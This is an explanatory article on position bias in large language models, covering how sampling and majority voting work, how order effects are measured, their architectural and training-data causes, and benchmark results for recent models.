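# Position bias in large language models, and repeated voting as a remedy for it and for hallucination

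## How a language model chooses among options, and what voting means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to pick one item from a list, such as the right answer to an exam question, the better of two essays, or one product out of eight. The choice should depend on the content of the items, but it can also depend on where each item appears in the prompt (the text the model receives). This tendency is called position bias. A common remedy is to ask the model several times and keep the most frequent answer. People also use this method to filter out hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. How much it helps depends on why the repeated answers differ, which depends on how a model produces an answer.

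### From prompt to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) divides the process into four stages. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, then turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of computation, in which each position draws on the text before it. Finally, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, which typically contains 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and converts the scores into each token's probability of coming next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

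The model itself yields only the probabilities. Picking a token is a separate step, and there is more than one way to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

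$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the scores for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and ignore every other token. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%. At *T* = 0.5 they are 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 they are 41%, 25%, 19% and 15%. Raising *T* makes the model choose a token other than "A" more often, but doesn't change the ranking. As *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

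In a long answer, one unlucky draw can affect all the text that follows, because each token depends on the text before it. A different word in the second sentence can lead to different reasoning and a different result. An answer drawn this way is called a sample. Two samples from the same prompt can disagree even though the model and the probabilities for the first token were identical.

### Three settings in which order matters

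A multiple-choice prompt consists of a question, a set of labels and a text for each label, as in "Which metal is liquid at room temperature: (A) iron, (B) mercury, (C) tin or (D) zinc?" If the model answers directly, its choice depends on the probabilities it assigns to the four label tokens at the end of the prompt. If mercury is moved to the last place, the correct label becomes "D", and the model computes new probabilities because the prompt has changed. It won't necessarily give "D" the same probability it gave "B" before.

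Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put this in a general form that also fits other tasks. A prompt combines a query *q* with *K* segments of information, in an order π:

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, s_{\pi(K)})$$

Here φ is the template that writes everything out as one text. Ideally, performance would be the same for every order π. The number of possible orders grows very fast, from 2 for two options to 24 for four, 40,320 for eight, and about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. Li and colleagues ran their exam experiments on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subject areas. They placed the correct option at "(A)" for all questions, then at "(B)", and so on. In some runs the model had to name a label at once, and in others the prompt included "Let's think step by step", which elicits a chain of thought (written reasoning before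 the answer). Some recent models have a reasoning mode that produces a long chain of thought without this prompt.

In the multiple-choice exam format, "(A)" normally comes first, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter "A". The preference for a letter is called label bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), an early study of the problem, found that label bias had a larger and more regular effect than position in the models of its day.

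The second setting is judging, in which a model receives a question and two responses and decides which response is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to produce training signals, because human graders are slow and expensive. Position bias has affected this practice from the start. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first response.

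The difference between repeating a prompt and reordering it is also easiest to see in judging. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of responses, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts departed from the most frequent verdict on that pair, but the rate ranged from zero for about three in ten pairs to 56% for one. At temperature 0 the disagreement shrank but did not disappear. Yagubyan suggests technical causes on the provider's servers, such as rounding and the grouping of requests. That may be right, but Yagubyan also shuffled which response came first from trial to trial, so some of the disagreement could be due to order rather than chance.

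*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) separated the effect of order from that of chance by testing four small open models with greedy decoding on 100 pairs of responses. Repeating a pair in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the two responses changed between 19 and 47 of each model's verdicts. Repeating the first prompt fifty times under these conditions would therefore have produced perfect agreement without revealing any effect of order. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that the larger, general language models of 2026 hardly change their verdicts after a swap. All eight typed decision models in the same tests did change verdicts. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed option in a single pass and writes no text, which makes it cheap enough to judge at scale.

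The third setting covers longer lists of documents or products. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The model writes an answer without naming a document, so its choice of document shows only in whether the answer is right.

When a model chooses between products, there may be no right answer to check. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, shuffled the products at random, and let models buy one on behalf of a customer. A product's position affected its sales both when the model saw a picture of the page and when it received a plain ranked list, so the page layout cannot be the whole cause. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia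 and Guo (2026) used the smallest version of this task, in which a model sees two product cards and replies "Left" or "Right". They point out that if each product comes first half the time, counting choices across orders cannot by itself distinguish a model that always takes the first card from one with no preference, because both will choose each product in 50% of trials.

### The original voting procedure

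Voting over samples became a standard technique through a paper from Google. Before it, the usual approach to reasoning problems was to elicit a chain of thought and decode it greedily, which gives one chain and one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the single chain with many. Their procedure, self-consistency, has four steps:

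1. Write a prompt that elicits reasoning. For arithmetic they put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning, before the question.
2. Draw many samples from this one prompt at a temperature above zero. Their main experiments drew 40, each independently of the others.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample, for instance the number after "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

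In symbols, if the *m* samples end in answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, step 4 returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator **1** is one if sample *i* gave answer *a* and zero otherwise. This is a majority vote in the loose sense, since the winner does not need half of the votes. If 15 of 40 samples give 18 and the other 25 scatter over ten different numbers, with no more than four votes each, then 18 wins with an agreement of 37.5%.

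The gains were large for the models of 2022. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also weighted each sample by the probability the model assigned to it, corrected for length. This gave 74.1%, so simple counting did about as well.

The paper hypothesizes that voting works because correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same final answer more often than incorrect chains do. In one of its examples, about a woman who sells eggs, two of the three sampled chains reach $18 in different ways, while the third makes a mistake and gets a different answer. Voting helps here because the samples do not all make the same mistake. It also requires answers that a program can compare. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare, but for free text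 somebody has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

All 40 samples come from one prompt, so if the prompt lists options, their order is the same for every sample. Asking about the options in several orders and then voting is a different procedure, although people often describe both as "asking several times".

### Errors that scatter and errors that recur

The term hallucination originally meant text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, such as a summary with a claim that the article does not contain. It now covers false statements of almost any kind. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that this broad use groups together failures with different causes. They focus on confabulations, which are wrong claims that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant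 details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered with the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes with KRAS G12D, which is not. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors, such as those caused by a common misconception in the training data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Wrong guesses can easily differ from one another because 364 dates are wrong and only one is right. A vote over these three samples would be a three-way tie between wrong dates. Variation between samples is therefore not enough for a vote to recover the truth, because the correct answer must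 also appear more often than any single wrong one. That might happen in the sotorasib case, but in the birthday case repetition can at most show that the model is guessing.

The same paper includes a case that falls in between. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct number is 1. The answers vary, but any vote over them selects a wrong number, possibly by a large majority.

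A stable error is a wrong answer that a model repeats in most or all samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied the strict form, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer, and compared models of different sizes. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about as frequent or increased. If that pattern holds, voting will have fewer errors to correct in better models, and a larger share of the errors these models still make will be the same in every sample.

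### Two meanings of "round"

"Several rounds" of asking can be either independent or interactive. Rounds are independent when every answer starts from the same prompt, with no earlier answers included, as in the procedure of Wang and colleagues. Rounds are interactive when the prompt includes earlier answers, for instance when several models are given one another's solutions and then answer again. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" in the same conversation is also interactive, because the first answer is now part of the prompt and affects the probabilities of every token that follows.

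Merely telling a model how others voted can change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence to their judging prompts claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse response, and several of the typed decision models then sided with the alleged majority. In an interactive round, models may therefore agree because they copy one another.

The samples are independent only in the sense that the random draws do not influence one another. Forty samples from one model still share the training data, the prompt and the order of the options, and any error that comes from these will show up in all forty. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, states that wrong answers lose the vote when they are spread over many values but win it when they gather on one.

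Whether an error counts as stable thus depends on what changes between one asking and the next. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the verdicts stayed the same when the question was repeated, but up to 47% reversed when the two responses traded places. A misconception from the training data would persist through both. We therefore need to know which errors repetition removes before deciding how many times to ask.

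## What position bias is, how it is measured and why it arises

The cleanest way to define an answer that does not depend on order is in terms of probabilities. Let *c* stand for the content a model chooses, that is, the text of the option and not its letter. Ideally, for every option *o* and any two orders π and π′,

$$P(c = o \mid x_\pi) = P(c = o \mid x_{\pi'})$$

In the question about the liquid metal, for instance, the chance that the model picks mercury should not depend on where mercury appears among the options. Position bias is a change in that chance caused by the option's position. Li and colleagues' ideal, equal performance in every order, is less strict because it concerns only the average score on a whole dataset. A model can meet this ideal and still change its answers to many questions when the order changes, as long as it gains as many correct answers as it loses.

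Because the equality concerns probabilities, it leaves room for chance. A model that picks mercury 70% of the time in every order will sometimes answer mercury in one order and tin in the next, and that is ordinary sampling noise. To tell noise from position bias, an experimenter can check whether answers differ more between orders than within one, or use greedy decoding, as Shaik and colleagues did. A real preference for content is easier to recognise, because it follows the option around. A model that picks tin wherever tin stands gets the question wrong without any position bias. (The ideal has exceptions. An option such as "both of the above" changes its meaning when it moves, and a good reader should respond to that.)

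Label bias is harder to separate. As a rough picture, split the score of an option into a part for its content, a part for its label and a part for its position:

$$\text{score} = u_{\text{content}} + a_{\text{label}} + b_{\text{position}}$$

No real model computes its answer by this formula, but it shows why the letter and place bonuses are hard to separate. As long as "A" comes first, an experiment can measure only their sum. Moving the answer texts among the four slots does not separate them, because each label stays in its slot. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer of each question through all four slots and found that some models avoid "D", but the design could not show whether they avoid the letter or the last place.

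### Three measures and a worked example

Let acc<sub>*k*</sub> be a model's accuracy when the correct option stands at position *k* for every question, as in the exam experiments of Li and colleagues. The accuracy spread is the difference between the best and the worst of these figures:

$$\Delta = \max_k \text{acc}_k - \min_k \text{acc}_k$$

The flip rate needs no answer key. For *N* items and a set Π of orders, it is the share of items on which at least two orders lead to different content:

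$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[c_i(\pi) \neq c_i(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi, \pi' \in \Pi\right]$$

Trying all *n*! orders is expensive. A cheaper set consists of the *n* rotations, in which every option moves one place along and the last one comes round to the front, so that each option visits each place once. The distribution of chosen positions is a plain count. If *k<sub>i</sub>* is the position of the option chosen on item *i*, then

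$$q_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[k_i = k]$$

With the correct answers spread evenly over the positions, *q<sub>k</sub>* should be close to 1/*n* everywhere.

Suppose a model answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly wherever the correct option is placed, and answers "A" to all the rest. When the correct option is always at A, the model scores 100%, but half of that score comes from defaulting to "A". When the correct option is always at B, C or D, it scores 50%. Its balanced accuracy, the mean over the four positions, is (100 + 50 + 50 + 50)/4 = 62.5%, and its spread is 50 points. The table compares this model with one that answers the same half correctly and picks at random on the rest.

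| | Answers "A" when it does not know | Guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the correct option at A | 100% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with the correct option at B, C or D | 50% | 62.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy spread | 50 points | 0 points |
| Share of answers at A, with a balanced key | 62.5% | 25% |
| Flip rate over four rotations | 50% | about 49% |

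Balanced accuracy is the same for both models. Averaging over positions removes any advantage from favouring a position that often holds the correct answer, but it also hides the bias. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that a model that always names one letter scores 25%. The flip rates are also nearly equal, although only one of the models favours a position. When the guessing model does not know the answer, it picks the same content in all four rotations only once in 64 times. The flip rate also depends on how many orders the experimenter tries. With two orders instead of four, the guessing model flips on 37.5% of the items. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for how often the answer changes when the order stays the same.

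A model with a low flip rate can still give wrong answers. *Maya a1* (2026) tested gemma4-31b, an open language model, on three small classification sets, using every rotation of the options. On 58 tickets with three options, no answer flipped and accuracy was 96.6%, so the model must have got the same two tickets wrong in every rotation. On 82 hardware items with five options, gemma4-31b flipped on 2.4%, while Laya, a decision model that generates no text, flipped on 31.7%.

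The accuracy spread can be zero for a model whose choices depend entirely on order. If a model picks the first of two options on half of the questions and the second on the other half, it scores 50% wherever the correct option is placed, even though swapping the options changes every answer. The spread can also be large by chance. A model that samples its answers and has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the order, will typically show a spread of about 8 points across four positions.

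How often a model chooses each position depends on the answer key. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering over research papers, a system answered 50 four-option questions with 84% accuracy. It chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Only eight answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 choices of D were correct. If the key contained exactly 14 Ds, the system chose D in all eight errors, but if the key contained more, the preference for D was weaker. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues reduce this dependence on the key in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by computing accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D. They call each figure a recall and measure bias as the standard deviation of the four recalls. In the worked example the recalls are 100%, 50%, 50% and 50%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points.

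All these measures use only the final choice. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original machine-learning experiment from a version with a planted flaw. Even when a model chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning.

### The gap of 13 to 75 points

A much-quoted figure for order effects rests on yet another measure. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and reported gaps of approximately 13% to 75%. They used the answer key to find the best and the worst order for each question separately. If *M<sub>i</sub>*(π) is one when the model gets question *i* right in order π and zero otherwise, the gap is

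$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\max_\pi M_i(\pi) - \min_\pi M_i(\pi)\right]$$

This is the share of questions on which whether the model is right depends on the order. Over the same orders, it is at least as large as the accuracy spread, which is measured with the correct option at the same position in every question, and it can be far larger. For the guessing model in the worked example, the gap over four rotations would be about 34 points, although the spread is zero.

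| Question set (number of options) | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, worst to best | Gap | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, worst to best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 84.3 | 71.7 to 94.6 | 22.9 | 72.3 | 48.3 to 91.4 | 43.1 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 92.3 | 84.2 to 97.3 | 13.1 | 64.0 | 24.6 to 98.7 | 74.1 |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 57.0 | 27.0 to 80.0 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 to 72.0 | 70.0 |
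| High-school chemistry (4) | 71.9 | 48.3 to 90.1 | 41.8 | 44.8 | 16.3 to 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Professional law (4) | 66.1 | 53.4 to 78.2 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 23.7 to 74.3 | 50.6 |

The smallest and largest published gaps both come from the logical deduction set. The table covers prompts without worked examples, but with one, two or five examples, the gaps ran from 9.4 to 81 points.

Later works do not always quote the range correctly. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes it as performance decrements of 13% to 75%. The largest drop from the usual order was 39.4 points, and the rest of the 74-point gap consists of gains. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, a summary by the original authors, more accurately uses the word "fluctuations". Using one fixed order is unlikely to cause a loss of this size, because the worst order differs from question to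 question and finding it requires the answer key.

### Separating the letter from the place

Zheng and colleagues tested 19 open models and gpt-3.5-turbo. The models favoured different answer positions. On MMLU, llama-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when it was at D, while falcon-inst-40B scored 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. The scores of gpt-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

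Zheng and colleagues tested whether the letter or its position in the list caused the bias. They first shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter could then appear in any position, so a preference for a position would average out in the recall of each letter. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of the recalls hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points, which suggests that the letters caused the bias. The researchers then removed the labels and had the models choose among the option texts. The standard deviation for gpt-3.5-turbo fell to 1.0. Averaged over all 20 models, it fell by 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA.

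This is good evidence that letters caused most of the bias in these models, but the tests changed other things too. Shuffled labels make prompts odd, and the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo dropped from 67.2% to 63.9%. When the labels were removed, the software chose an open model's answer by comparing the probabilities of whole option texts, corrected for length, instead of the probabilities of the letters. That change may explain part of the fall in bias, and it also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

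Some models did not follow this pattern. When the labels were removed, the standard deviation on MMLU rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for llama-2-13B and from 4.1 to 4.9 for llama-2-70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain letters and a preference for certain positions had partly cancelled each other out in these models. In llama-30B the standard deviation fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, so most of the bias remained. They conclude that position bias, as distinct from a preference for letters, exists but is irregular and depends on the model and the task.

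Later work has found cases where position clearly matters. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists, in one condition with 160 candidates, and most models picked heavily from the early part. Similar preferences remained when the experimenters reversed the numbering so that the list began with the highest number, which shows that these models were following the order and not the numbers. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions rather than answer them. These models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Letters therefore reduced a preference for the first position in this task, whereas they were the main source of bias in the 2023 experiments. The result of Zheng and colleagues is best read as a finding about short lettered lists and the models of that year.

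### How attention favours the beginning of a prompt

Language models are built on a network called a transformer. In each of its layers, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in the numbers of other tokens, with weights that add up to one. The usual design includes a causal mask, which sets the weight of every later token to zero, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. In a list of four options, option D's tokens can therefore draw on A, B and C, while option A's tokens cannot draw on any other option. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces position bias to this mask, which it treats as a graph in which information flows only forwards.

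A single layer of this kind does not necessarily favour the beginning. If each token in a three-token prompt spreads its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the last token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. In the second layer the last token again draws equally on all three, but the second token is now half made up of the first, and the shares of the first, second and third tokens become 61%, 28% and 11%. After a third layer they are about 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows with each further layer because it contributes to the last token both directly and through every token in between.

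Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. They considered a network that consists of attention alone and whose weights stay within bounds. As the number of layers *t* grows, the share of the first token in every later token approaches 100%, while the share of token *j* is at most

$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon)^t$$

for constants *C* and ε between zero and one. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) worked out the exact shares for the case of even weights. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length and *H* is the number of layers, the influence on the last token has the density

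$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!} \left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

For one layer, this equals 1 at every position. For two layers, a token one tenth of the way into the prompt has about 22 times the influence of a token nine tenths of the way in. The derivation uses no trained weights, so this tendency exists before training.

### Position encoding, residual connections and the pull of recent text

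Models also need explicit information about word order, which they get from a position encoding. One scheme, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens by *m* for every token of distance between them. Another, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. According to Wu and colleagues, both schemes favour nearby tokens within a layer, but ALiBi does so much more strongly.

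Over many layers, this pull towards recent text competes with the growing weight of the beginning. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues calculated that a token's influence peaks at a distance of roughly

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With *m* = 0.1 and 32 layers, the peak lies about 300 tokens back. Doubling the layers moves it to about 600 tokens back, while keeping 32 layers and raising *m* to 0.5 moves it to about 50.

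The attention-only theory has an obvious problem, which is that deep models in actual use do not end up with all influence on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to residual connections. These carry a token's old numbers past the attention step and add them to the new ones, so that each layer changes a token only in part. In the theory, one layer becomes the mixture

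$$R = (1 - \lambda)\,I + \lambda A$$

where *A* holds the attention weights, *I* leaves every token as it was, and λ is the strength of attention in that layer. In the three-token example with λ = ½, the shares in the last token are 17%, 17% and 67% after one layer and 32%, 24% and 44% after two. The middle token now contributes least. The same U-shape appears in long prompts, where models often make the poorest use of information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

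Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited depth, influence collapses onto the first token only if the sum of λ over the layers is infinite. They then estimated λ for each layer of trained models and compared each position's predicted influence with its measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. This improvement makes the architectural account of influence fairly convincing.

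However, influence measures how much a token contributes to the state from which the model predicts its answer, and the model can still reject a text that contributes a great deal to that state. Also, if the architecture fixed the direction of the bias, models of the same design should all be biased in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among Llama models of different sizes that had the same training data.

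### Preferences for letters inside the network

A model may assign different probabilities to the label tokens before the content of the options has any effect, a starting preference called a prior. One possible source is token frequency, since "A" is also an English word and probably occurs more often in text than "D", as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* points out. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because on 1,000 questions with a balanced answer key, gpt-3.5-turbo chose C 32.3% of the time and A 22.5%.

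Interpretability researchers, who look for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, have traced some of these preferences to specific components. *Anchored Answers* (2024) studied the GPT-2 models, which tend to answer "A". Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward block that adds stored vectors to the vector representing each token. The study translated the stored vectors into scores for vocabulary tokens and found some that favour "A" when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* used a more direct test called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts with different correct answers, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that state has a causal effect on the letter the model chooses.

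*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove position bias from reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. It used contrasting prompts to find the directions in a model's internal numbers that represent "the selected answer is at position A", and likewise for the other letters, then deleted the components along those directions. For a model based on DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on mathematics questions and from 15.0 to 7.7 on MMLU. For Skywork-Llama-8B, deletion did not reduce the spread on the mathematics questions (7.6 before, 7.7 after). Some models, but not all, evidently store much of the bias in a form simple enough to delete. DeBERTa also has no causal mask, so this kind of bias can arise without one-directional attention.

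### Patterns in training data and in the prompt

Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks from scratch to study how training data affects position bias. Each input contained eight labelled items and then a ninth, which belonged to the same class as at least one of the eight. The network had to label the ninth item. In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. Deeper networks still favoured the beginning, as the theory predicts, but no U-shape appeared. In the second experiment, the match in the training data was always the first or the last of the eight. Networks with a position encoding did well when the match was at either end and worse when it was in the middle. A network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

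This seems to conflict with the account of Herasimchyk and colleagues, in which the U-shape follows from the architecture. But they took their values of λ from trained models, and training may determine those values, so the two explanations can both be right. It is not yet known how much of the U-shape in a large commercial model comes from its training data.

A model could learn position bias from training questions whose correct answers are unevenly placed. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that when models write the questions, LLaMA models tend to place the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C, while nearly all of them seldom use D.

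Worked examples in the prompt can have the same effect within a single conversation. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy spread on MMLU with no examples and then with five from a published collection. The spread rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, from 8.6 to 19.8 for Qwen3-30B, and from 1.6 to 10.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. They point out that the correct labels in such examples may be unevenly distributed, and that the model can copy the imbalance. Examples don't always increase the spread, which fell from 7.8 to 3.4 for Qwen3-32B. Examples can also change the direction of a bias. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, llama-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five.

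### Why the bias grows when there is less reason to choose

When the right answer is obvious, the content of the options usually outweighs all of these influences. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied how much the content helped a model choose. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers shown in both orders. In the easiest condition, the prompt included a passage that contained the correct answer, and the other answer was plausible but wrong. They then removed the passage. In the last condition, they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily treated one as correct. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model gained when the "correct" answer came first instead of second.

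| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |

The size of the effect grows from left to right in every row. Its direction is much less regular, and Phi-4's preferred position switches twice. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three conditions without a numerical scale are not enough to establish a rate. In the last column, the models often gave no valid answer (Gemini 2 did so about 1,700 times in each order). That is a sensible response to two irrelevant options, but it lowered the accuracy. The prompts also labelled the answers A and B, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for a position from a preference for a letter.

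Labruna and colleagues showed five models 807 pairs of real replies from an online debating forum, without the post that the replies addressed, and asked which was more persuasive. All five did better when the more persuasive reply came second. Phi-4 got 82.0% right in that order and 17.8% in the other. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this preference from online discussions, where a stronger argument often follows a weaker one in order to rebut it. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

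The effect can grow even if the preference itself does not get stronger. For example, in the rough score from the beginning of this section, the better of two options could have a content advantage *u* while first place adds a fixed bonus of 1. At temperature 1, the model then picks the better option with probability σ(*u* + 1) when it stands first and σ(*u* − 1) when it stands second, where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). These probabilities are 99% and 95% for *u* = 4, 88% and 50% for *u* = 1, and 73% and 27% for *u* = 0. The difference grows from 4 to 38 to 46 percentage points because the content advantage shrinks while the bonus stays the same.

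Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had proposed much the same explanation in 2023, that order matters when a model is uncertain which of its top two or three candidates is right. The sensitive questions often had close rivals, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" in a question about what most items in shops are, even when on sale. When the models were asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, they answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions, but that figure means little without the rate for the other questions. The placement experiments are more informative. For GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA, putting the two leading candidates first and last and then swapping them reproduced 62.9% of the whole gap. Fixing them in the first two places and reordering everything else reproduced only 22.7%.

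Uncertainty does not explain every flip, though. *Tampered ML* looked at cases in which a model identified the original experiment in one order but not in the other, and had Claude Opus 4.7 read the reasons the model gave when it was right. For the more capable models, over 86% of these reasons correctly described the planted flaw. The figure was 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, although this model had one of the most visible position effects. In these cases the model found the flaw rather than guessing, yet it chose the flawed version when the two experiments changed places. To explain this, *Tampered ML* offers only the hypothesis that reading the flawed text distorts how the model judges the original. These cases do not fit the worked example's division into questions the model knew and questions it did not, because whether the model acts on what it can work out depends on the order in which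 it reads.

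## How strong position bias is in recent models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured position bias in exam questions, judging, shopping and quiz writing. Some of the effects are too small to tell from chance, while one small model recommended the first of two products in about 97% of trials. One possible explanation for this range, based on the rough score in the previous section, is that each model gives certain positions a fixed bonus, which matters little when one option is clearly better and much more when the options are close.

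### Exam questions

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a test of eight models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The exam part used about 14,000 English MMLU questions, each asked four times with the correct option in a different position each time, for about 56,000 prompts per model and format. The table shows accuracy spreads in percentage points, with all models run at temperature 0 and reasoning mode off.

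| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, five examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
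| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Given five examples and asked to answer directly, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct option was B than when it was A. A score from that format would be a poor measure of what the model knows.

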